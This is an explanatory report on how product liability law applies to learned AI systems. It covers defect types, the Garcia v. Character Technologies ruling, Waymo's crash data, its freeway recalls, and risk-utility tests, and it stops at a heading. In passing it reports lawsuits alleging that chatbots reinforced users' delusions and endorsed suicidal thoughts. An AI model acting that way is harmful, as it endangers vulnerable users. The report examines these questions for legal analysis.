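# What counts as a defect in an AI system that is safer on average but makes strange errors

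## Product defects and learned models: the basics

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause. Courts and legislatures developed it for products like cars, bottles and drugs. They now have to apply it to learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Driverless cars, chatbots and programs that read medical scans all use such software. A learned system can cause fewer injuries than the people who used to do the same work and still fail in ways they would not, which makes it hard to say when the system is defective.

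Suppose that one model of driverless car injures a fifth as many people per mile as human drivers do on the same roads. In bright daylight, a car of this model drives at full speed into the side of a white lorry crossing the road, and a passenger in the lorry loses a leg. Any attentive human driver would have braked. The manufacturer answers that human drivers would have injured five times as many people over the same distance. The passenger still wants to know why a car sold to the public failed to detect a lorry.

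The numbers are invented, but a similar error has happened. In *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the legal scholar Son Tan Nguyen (2026) cites the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to tell a white tractor-trailer from the bright sky, and the driver died. Autopilot was a driver-assistance feature, so the driver was supposed to be watching, whereas the imagined car has no one in that role. In this report, a strange error is one that a competent person in the same position would almost never make.

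### What an injured person has to prove

The passenger must prove that the thing that caused the injury is a product, that it had a defect, that the defect caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates, usually bodily harm or property damage.

A person can sue over a defective product without having bought it. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces this to the arrival of the motor car. In the nineteenth century, only someone with a contract with the seller could sue, so in practice the dealer could sue the car maker but the driver could not. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century New York case, ended that rule and gave drivers, and even pedestrians, a claim against the manufacturer.

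Product liability claims were at first claims in negligence, in which the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which came later, the defendant pays "without proof of negligence or ill intent", as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* puts it. People often call all of product liability law "strict liability", which is misleading because how strict the law is depends a great deal on the kind of defect the claimant alleges.

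### Three kinds of defect, and two Restatements

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from the maker's own plan. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so every unit made to that plan shares it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious. Warnings matter a good deal for a diagnostic program whose output a doctor reads, but they do little for the passenger in the lorry, who never saw the car's manual.

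American product liability is mostly state law and varies by state, so lawyers rely on summaries of the law called the Restatements of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, writes and revises them. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Many courts have adopted section 402A of the Restatement (Second), published in 1965, which makes the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product liable even if the seller took all possible care.

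When the Institute wrote section 402A, most cases looked like the exploding bottle, and Sharkey explains why strict liability suited them. The manufacturer could test its goods, track mishaps, and spread the losses through insurance or a slightly higher price. The injured customer had little hope of proving what went wrong on an assembly line. Claims about designs and warnings later became more common, and these reasons carried less weight for them. Any design involves trade-offs, and a court that finds a design defective condemns every unit of the product. So courts began to ask juries whether the good features of a design outweighed the bad. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third), published in 1998, followed this change. It kept strict liability for manufacturing defects and applied a reasonableness standard to designs and warnings.

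A US court may apply any of several tests to a claim like the passenger's:

- Under the **consumer expectations test**, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- Under the **risk-utility test**, a design is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh what it would cost, in money and usefulness, to avoid them.
- Where courts require a **reasonable alternative design**, as section 2 does, the claimant must also point to a feasible different design that would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost.
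- The **malfunction doctrine** lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of the specific fault.

According to Sharkey, most US courts now use some form of the risk-utility test for designs, but the Third Restatement's demanding version of the alternative-design requirement has not spread widely. Which test applies depends on the state where the passenger sues, and it can decide the lorry case.

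### How a learned system comes to have a fault

Nguyen makes the usual technical distinction between traditional software, which follows instructions that someone wrote in advance, and AI systems, which developers build from data and learning algorithms, but lawyers need to know a little more than that.

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. A program takes an input, such as a camera image, performs a long series of multiplications and additions using the weights, and produces an output, such as "obstacle ahead". Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The training program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter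 round of training on examples chosen for some purpose. Retraining produces a new version of the model, using different data, a different objective or more training.

People write the code that runs all this, but none of it contains a rule about white lorries. A May 2026 article in the National Law Review predicts that developers will use this as a defence, arguing that the usual analysis of design defects may not fit when no identifiable piece of programming produced a given output. The defence seems weaker than it sounds, because developers choose the training data, the tests a model must pass before release, the sensors that feed it and the hand-written safeguards around it. A claimant can attack any of those choices without identifying which weights caused the error.

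The absence of a rule does make repair harder. For example, a toy braking system might have only two weights. It scores each object ahead by adding 0.5 times the object's apparent size to 1 times its contrast with the background, both measured from 0 to 1, and brakes when the score reaches 0.8.

| Object ahead | Size | Contrast | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
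| Dark lorry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.35 (brakes) | 1.62 (brakes) |
| White lorry, bright sky | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.55 (drives on) | 0.82 (brakes) |
| Bridge over the road | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.70 (drives on) | 1.00 (brakes) |

After the crash, the engineers retrain the system on pictures of white lorries, and the weight on size rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The car now stops for white lorries, but it also brakes hard under bridges, with traffic behind it. Engineers call this a regression, meaning a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and each affects a great many outputs. Engineers can test for side effects and limit them, so fixing one error need not cause another. But they cannot assume that a change will affect only the cases they meant to fix, as they often can when they correct a line in a hand-written rule.

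### Why the fault is usually one of design

Every car of that model carries a copy of the same weights, so any of them would very probably have done the same thing given the same road, light and lorry. This is why lawyers mostly class the errors of learned systems as design defects.

Some faults in a driverless car are manufacturing defects, such as a cracked camera lens or a copy of the weights corrupted during an update, because they make one car differ from others of the same design. The passenger's lawyer would much rather put the failure to brake in this category too, and could argue that the maker surely intended its cars to brake for lorries, so this car departed from its intended design. But no manufacturer intends its products to injure people. If falling short of the maker's hopes were enough, every bad design would be a manufacturing defect, and the distinction between the two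 would disappear.

Whether a flaw is classified as a manufacturing defect or a design defect matters a great deal. If a bottle explodes because it was cracked, the bottler is liable even if only one bottle in ten million explodes, or if its bottles are safer than anyone else's. In a design claim, most US courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and a jury hears what alternatives the maker had, what they would have cost and how much good the product does. The manufacturer then has an obvious basis for introducing its injury record. The court is formally still judging the product rather than the engineers' behaviour, but much of the evidence is the same as in a negligence trial.

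Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University doubts that even this framework fits. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Duffourc argues that products with AI components show "behavior", whereas a defect is usually assessed as a static condition. The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies, but none for products.

### Whether AI software is a product

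The rules on defects apply only to products. A driverless car almost certainly counts as one, since its software is part of a physical vehicle. It is less clear whether a chatbot or a stand-alone diagnostic program does. If a court decides that such software is a service, those rules do not apply and the claimant has to prove negligence.

Courts first distinguished products from services to protect people who sell their judgment, such as doctors, accountants and architects. Sharkey quotes a California court that described a product as a physical article with an objectively measurable defect, and a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A chatbot fits neither description, because it is not a physical article and its output is not a human performance.

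On this point, lawyers most often cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company replied that its app was a service rather than a product. Florida follows section 402A, which does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as an automobile, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement adds that other things count as products when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. Garcia faced a line of cases, including suits over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which courts refused to treat words and ideas as products.

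The judge separated Garcia's allegations about what the chatbots wrote, about sex and about suicide, from her allegations about how the company had built the app. She alleged that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. An earlier Florida decision had treated the Lyft app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that it had distracted a driver, because the claim arose from the app and not from ideas expressed in it. The court applied the same reasoning and held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

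The line between program and information is easier to draw for a missing age check than for a wrong answer. When a scan-reading program wrongly reports "no tumour", the error is entirely in its output. A claimant would call this a failure of the program to do its job, the developer would call it information, and *Garcia* does not settle which description is correct.

*Garcia* is not a strong precedent either. One federal trial court decided it on a motion to dismiss, taking the allegations as true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court reached the merits. Lawyers also disagree about what it decided. The practice guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending their analysis of design to stand-alone AI systems. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability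 Claims*, describes the product question as still open after the ruling. The text of the order fits the first reading better, but it covers only one set of claims, on untested facts.

The developments of 2026 have not settled the matter:

- In February a California judge grouped a set of suits under the name California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There are twelve, according to the National Law Review, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Grouping the cases did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.
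- In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The court had declined to extend product liability to social media platforms, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports with regret. The plaintiffs won anyway, so losing the product argument need not mean losing the case.
- In May Google asked a court to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a user of its Gemini chatbot. Its argument, in the summary of MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), was that the complaint mentions design but is really about the chatbot's output. This is the *Garcia* line, turned to the defendant's advantage.
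- In October OpenAI was telling a Florida federal court, in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

Duffourc notes that the same gambling app was a product in one state but not in another. Courts ask whether an AI system's output works like a tangible product. Mark Geistfeld of New York University, in the abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), thinks this method is sound but incomplete, because the courts don't explain why tangibility should matter. Sharkey would drop tangibility and let a claim proceed when it concerns a risk of grave and widespread harm, a criterion that software with millions of users could easily meet.

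Australia's consumer law has counted software as "goods" since 2010, and Nguyen sees no good reason to treat AI systems differently. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive also expressly includes software. In the United States, however, an injured user of a stand-alone program may have to argue that it is a "product" before any court considers whether it was defective.

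## Fewer injuries overall, unfamiliar errors: the evidence

The manufacturer in the lorry case answers that its cars injure a fifth as many people per mile as human drivers do. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports slightly better figures from real driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million of those miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. In 2026 its cars also repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, and in November California banned them from the state's freeways.

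### The crash record

The gap is widest for the worst crashes. Waymo's cars have 0.01 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, compared with an estimated 0.21 for people driving under similar conditions. Over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, that is about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Luck may have kept Waymo's count low, but even the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be some 85% below the human benchmark. For crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, the rates per million miles are 0.29 for Waymo and 1.61 for human drivers.

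Waymo counts a crash whoever caused it, and it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The improvement varies a good deal with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
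| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles, side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. This may be because a careful car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do little about the driver behind. Waymo's cars may also brake or stop where following drivers do not expect it. Waymo's totals do not separate crashes by these two causes, and the company does not assign fault, which it calls a legal question.

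Insurance claims give some indication, because whether an insurer pays depends partly on who was responsible. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. This favours the innocent explanation but does not rule out the other one.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, but human crashes and miles that match Waymo's are hard to find. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leaves out freeways.

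It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human count because both drivers' miles are in the human total. A collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's count because only the Waymo car's miles are in Waymo's total. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each human crash once would cut the human rate nearly in half and make Waymo look worse than it is.

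Waymo also adjusts for location. Crashes are more common in dense districts, where it does much of its driving, so it weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. The choice of benchmark strongly affects the reported reduction in injuries. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly because the human rates differ.

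Finally, crashes by human drivers are underreported. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, but human drivers often do not call the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may be off for a particular city, but Waymo's rate is well below the benchmark even without it. Waymo makes no correction for serious-injury and airbag crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

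Outside researchers have accepted at least the basic comparison. In a comment for Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute said that the company now drives enough miles to compare crash rates directly, and that the agreement between cities strengthens the conclusions. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety praised Waymo for publishing the data, which falls short of endorsing the results. Waymo chose both comments for its website and largely produced the peer-reviewed papers behind the method. Still, anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculations, and the difference would disappear only if the human injury rate were overstated more than fivefold.

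The scope of the comparison is easier to dispute. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones and those in old cars. Waymo would like a figure for sober, attentive drivers but knows of no good data on how many miles they drive. When the Swiss Re study compared Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, the reduction in bodily injury claims was still 90%. Average risk can also fall while the risk to some group of people rises. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough in a separate review before each software release, and does not offer these figures as proof that they are.

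### The freeway failures

Waymo began public rides on freeways only in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it changed its procedures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

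The recall followed in June. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report lists all 3,871 recalled cars as having the defect, as expected when every car runs the same software. A recall is a regulatory step and does not decide whether a product is defective under the tests that courts use in injury claims. NHTSA received the first version of the report on 17 June, the day after Waymo began installing a software update on the cars. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

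The remedy did not stop the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the later recall documents, eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The best-known happened on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 began to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

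California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November and made the order public on 17 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson cites the danger to construction workers and stresses that the new incidents came after corrective actions taken after 18 May. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It nevertheless stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The ban has no end date, and before it can be lifted, Waymo has to show the department that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

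On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, one again for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to the second recall, in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The June recall report lists its 13 incursions but mentions no collision or injury.

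| Recall | Cars | Reported harm | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | None mentioned | Update on every car by 29 June, but similar incidents from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No collisions or injuries | Still in development; cars stay off freeways |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | Update complete on 6 November |

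The fleet made other odd errors too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. In November 2026 NHTSA began asking whether the school-bus update had worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed it. NHTSA is also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

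Waymo's safety figures include none of the freeway incursions, because the company compares its crash rates with human drivers' only on surface streets. The good record and the bad incidents therefore come largely from different roads, and neither refutes the other. People also drive into construction zones, and without a human benchmark for freeways, the incursions do not show that Waymo is worse than human drivers there.

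Counting the incursions would hardly have changed the average. The June and November recalls describe 24 dated incursions. If each had injured someone and happened on streets the benchmark covers, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen from about 182 to 206, against roughly 1,023 expected from human drivers, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%. A system can have an excellent average and still have a serious, repeated fault, as long as the situation that triggers the fault is uncommon.

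### Why learned systems fail unlike people

A model's output can come to depend on an irrelevant feature if that feature often accompanies the right answer in the training examples. Researchers call this a shortcut. It works as long as the feature keeps accompanying the right answer, so ordinary testing on similar examples will not expose it.

In a well-known medical case, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial network for detecting melanoma on 130 moles, with and without surgical ink in the picture (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019). Dermatologists often mark the skin in purple ink next to a mole they intend to remove, so ink tends to appear near suspicious moles. Without ink, the network raised false alarms on 17 of the 107 harmless moles and missed one of the 23 melanomas. With ink, it raised 58 false alarms and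 missed no melanomas. Cropping the ink out of the pictures reduced the false alarms to three.

No dermatologist would diagnose cancer from a pen mark. In this case the shortcut caused false alarms, and the number of missed cancers, if anything, went down. Other shortcuts can cause missed diagnoses. If most of the training scans of collapsed lungs already show a chest drain, a network may rely on the drain and miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

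A second cause is input unlike anything in the training data. Training determines a model's behaviour fairly well in situations close to its examples, but much less well in situations far from them. The police manoeuvre on Interstate 280 may be an example. In a "traffic break", a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls encountering one for the first time after moving to California and slowing down without knowing what it was. Unlike a person, who can draw on years of knowing what police officers are for, a driving system has only what its developers put into it, through training or by hand.

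Waymo's June report gives misplaced priorities as a second possible cause of strange errors, besides failing to recognise something. A car may detect the cones correctly and still drive between them because the software ranks some other hazard higher, and training it on more pictures of cones would not fix that.

These errors differ from human ones mainly in that they repeat. One driver who strays into a closed lane tells us little about the next driver, who has different habits and eyesight and may be more alert. Seven Waymo cars made the same mistake on 18 May because they ran the same software and met the same kind of situation. Their errors therefore come in clusters, and a fault that looks negligible over a year can put several cars among road workers on one day. Shared software also makes faults quicker to fix. Waymo updated nearly 4,000 cars in two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain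 4,000 human drivers, though a failed update will fail on every car.

### What a clean record can prove

The skin-cancer network missed none of the 23 inked melanomas, but it might still miss others. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could be after a run of trials with no failures. Suppose each trial has the same small chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 0.05. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

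For the melanomas the bound is 3/23, so the network could be missing about one in eight. The same reasoning applies to Waymo's remark that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions. The November recall describes eleven of these incidents. With so few trials, the exact formula is slightly more accurate than the shortcut, and it gives an upper bound of 24%, or nearly one collision for every four incidents. The true figure may be far lower, but eleven incidents are too few to establish that. Several of the cars also drove into the same closure, so there were fewer than eleven independent trials.

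Deaths are so rare that comparing death rates takes an enormous number of miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is below the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. At the time this looked hopeless, because a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would have needed twelve and a half years.

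Waymo's June total fell just short of 275 million, and at the more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported that month, it would have passed the mark within days. But the calculation assumes no deaths at all, whoever was to blame. Waymo does not report deaths separately. It includes them in the category of serious injury or worse, which contains about three crashes, so the number of fatal crashes in its data lies somewhere between zero and three. Each one raises the bar. Treating every fatal crash as a single death, the figures are:

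| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound after 271.3 million miles (deaths per 100 million) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

If there had been three deaths, Waymo would have to drive at that pace without another until about the summer of 2028 to reach 711 million miles. The comparison is also rough, because 1.09 is a national average that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough to test deaths on their own. It cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 95% drop in serious crashes is better evidence, because the simulation is the company's own. That drop makes a lower death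 rate very likely, although there is not yet enough data on deaths to confirm it.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of its software, but all of these calculations treat them as the record of one product. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by version would leave too little data for each. An injured person sues over the version that was driving at the time, and that version may have logged only a few weeks of miles.

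## Defect as a safer design not adopted

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, but a court applying the risk-utility test compares the version that caused the injury with another version the manufacturer could have released. A car that injures a fifth as many people as human drivers do can still be found defective under this test if a safer version was available.

### What the claimant has to show

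Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". So the passenger in the lorry case has to propose an alternative design for the car. It might include radar, which does not depend on contrast, or a hand-written rule that brakes for any large object in the road, or a retrained model. The passenger must also show that this design would have prevented the injury or made it less severe.

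Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, explain what they were trying to do when they drafted section 2(b) as the American Law Institute's reporters. They wanted to put Learned Hand's formula for negligence into plain words. Hand, a federal appeals judge, set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. By this formula, it is negligent to leave out a precaution when

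*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution (its cost in money and lost usefulness), *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss if the accident happens. Most design changes reduce a risk without abolishing it, so for them *P* is better read as the amount by which the change lowers the probability.

Suppose radar adds $300 to the cost of a car and cuts the chance that the car will ever cause a serious crash from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If such a crash costs $2 million on average, the radar prevents an expected loss of 0.0002 × $2 million, or $400. The car without radar is therefore defective, because the radar costs less than the loss it would prevent, but it would not be defective if the radar cost $500.

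Twerski and Henderson kept the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule itself. Many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, and the two did not want to be known as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability".

Courts seldom hand a jury a formula. Many prefer a list of seven factors that John Wade, a law dean, published in 1973, as McWilliams (2014), in *An overview of the legal standard regarding product liability design defect claims*, notes. In short form they are:

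1. how useful the product is to its user and to the public
2. how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would probably be
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive
5. whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
6. whether users would know about the danger, because it is obvious or because of a warning
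7. whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance

This list could favor a manufacturer of driverless cars. Its car is useful to the public because it prevents injuries, and the obvious substitute, a human driver, is more dangerous. If a jury weighs all the car's benefits against all the injuries it causes, the manufacturer wins easily.

### Weighing one change at a time

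But a car without seat belts would also pass that test, since it is far more useful than no car. Owen (1997), in *Toward a Proper Test for Design Defectiveness*, therefore argues for "micro-balancing", in which the court weighs only the costs and benefits of the particular change the claimant proposes. For seat belts, the court would weigh their price and nuisance against the injuries they prevent.

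In *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, Owen surveyed appellate decisions and found that courts usually describe the test as weighing the product's risks against its utility. Owen thinks this description is wrong and that juries ordinarily weigh the narrower question anyway. McWilliams reports that courts using the risk-utility test have been moving from Wade's broad balance to the narrow one.

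Under micro-balancing, it matters much less that a car is "safer than a human". Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 injuries where the manufacturer's car causes 20. The same car with radar would also prevent those 80 injuries, and perhaps a few more. Since both designs prevent the 80, the comparison is only between the few extra injuries radar would prevent and the cost of fitting it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road at night. Marchant and Bazzi write in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that a human driver would probably not have seen her in time either. But the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light and works in the dark, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop. Uber had disabled automatic braking, and the operator in the driver's seat was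 watching a television show on a phone. Uber settled, so no court decided whether the car was defective. Under section 2(b), proof that a human driver would also have hit Herzberg would hardly have helped Uber, because the alternative was the same car with automatic braking switched on.

Marchant and Bazzi worry that manufacturers could face more liability as their driverless cars prevent more accidents, and might keep those cars off the road as a result. Driverless cars can avoid many crashes that human drivers cannot, so in almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it. The risk-utility test limits this danger because the manufacturer pays only for injuries that a worthwhile change would have prevented, but the manufacturer must still pay to defend the suits that fail.

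### Why its defenders insist on an alternative

Some courts treat a safer alternative as one factor among several. Twerski and Henderson think these courts misunderstand their own test. They write that an alternative design "lies at the very heart of risk-utility balancing". If a court weighs risks against benefits and finds a product unreasonably dangerous, it must believe either that the maker should have designed the product differently or that nobody should have sold it at all. American courts almost never take the latter view of a lawful product in wide use. Alcoholic drinks injure many people, for example, but removing the alcohol would make them useless to everyone who wants them, and courts leave the decision to ban them to legislatures. So courts only have to decide whether there was a better design.

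This argument applies well to learned systems. Suppose a claimant proves that a driverless car made an absurd mistake but cannot name anything the manufacturer should have done differently. A verdict for the claimant would mean that the car should not have been on the road. That would be an odd result of a rule meant to improve safety if the car injures a fifth as many people as human drivers do.

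Twerski and Henderson also reject the alternatives. They argue that making manufacturers pay for every injury their products cause would leave users with too little reason to be careful. This objection is weak in the lorry case, where the passenger could have done nothing. They say that asking what consumers expect would leave the verdict to "the jury's whim", because jurors would draw on their own experience instead of evidence.

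They make an exception for failures that nobody could reasonably have designed into a product. If a new car's steering fails as it leaves the dealership, for example, the claimant doesn't have to propose better steering. The passenger's lawyer would like to treat driving into a lorry in daylight as the same sort of failure.

### Alternatives that injure someone else

An alternative design that would have prevented the claimant's injury may injure other people. Under comment f, an official note to section 2, courts should consider the product's overall safety. An alternative design is not enough to show a defect if it would have prevented this injury but introduced other dangers "of equal or greater magnitude".

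Ford and Mazda relied on this kind of reasoning in *Mikolajczyk v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Supreme Court of Illinois decided in 2008. A drunk driver had hit James Mikolajczyk's Ford Escort from behind at high speed. The driver's seat gave way, and Mikolajczyk slid backwards and suffered severe brain injuries. The companies presented evidence that a yielding seat is safer overall than a rigid one across the range of collisions, and may protect the passenger behind. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had heard this evidence but had no instruction to weigh it.

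With a learned system, the other injuries might come from regressions. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries per billion miles. The car on sale, version A, causes 20, of which five come from strange errors. Its manufacturer could have released either of two other versions:

| Version | Injuries from strange errors | Injuries from ordinary errors | Total per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
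| A (on sale) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 21 | 21 |

Version B prevents four injuries and adds two. Because it adds less danger than it removes, it can count as an alternative if it does not cost too much. If the cars drive a billion miles a year and a serious injury costs $2 million, version B saves $4 million a year. Version A is therefore defective if version B costs $1 million a year more to run, but not if it costs $10 million more, regardless of the human figure of 100.

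Version C eliminates strange errors, but it prevents five injuries and causes six others. Under comment f, it is therefore not a reasonable alternative, regardless of its cost.

If version A is defective because version B was a safer design, then of the 20 people version A injures, the four whom version B would have spared can recover. The person hurt by the fifth strange error cannot, even if that error looks as absurd as the other four, because version B would not have prevented it. Version C would have, but it does not count as a safer design. That person's lawyer would have to find a narrower change that removes the fifth error without adding six ordinary ones. Version B would also injure two people whom version A would not. This is a separate problem about averages, which arose with airbags long before AI.

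No real court would have such clean numbers. Even if versions A and B each drove a billion miles, a gap of two injuries could easily be due to chance. If crashes occur independently, each version would typically need to drive about 36 billion miles for this difference in injury rates to be statistically significant. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 170 years. The parties would therefore have to rely on simulations and tests. Replaying four known crashes on version B is fairly easy, but finding the two new injuries means testing it on a huge range of ordinary driving. The evidence will thus tend to make a proposed fix look better than it is, which is a good reason for courts to take comment f seriously.

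### When a good record helped a manufacturer

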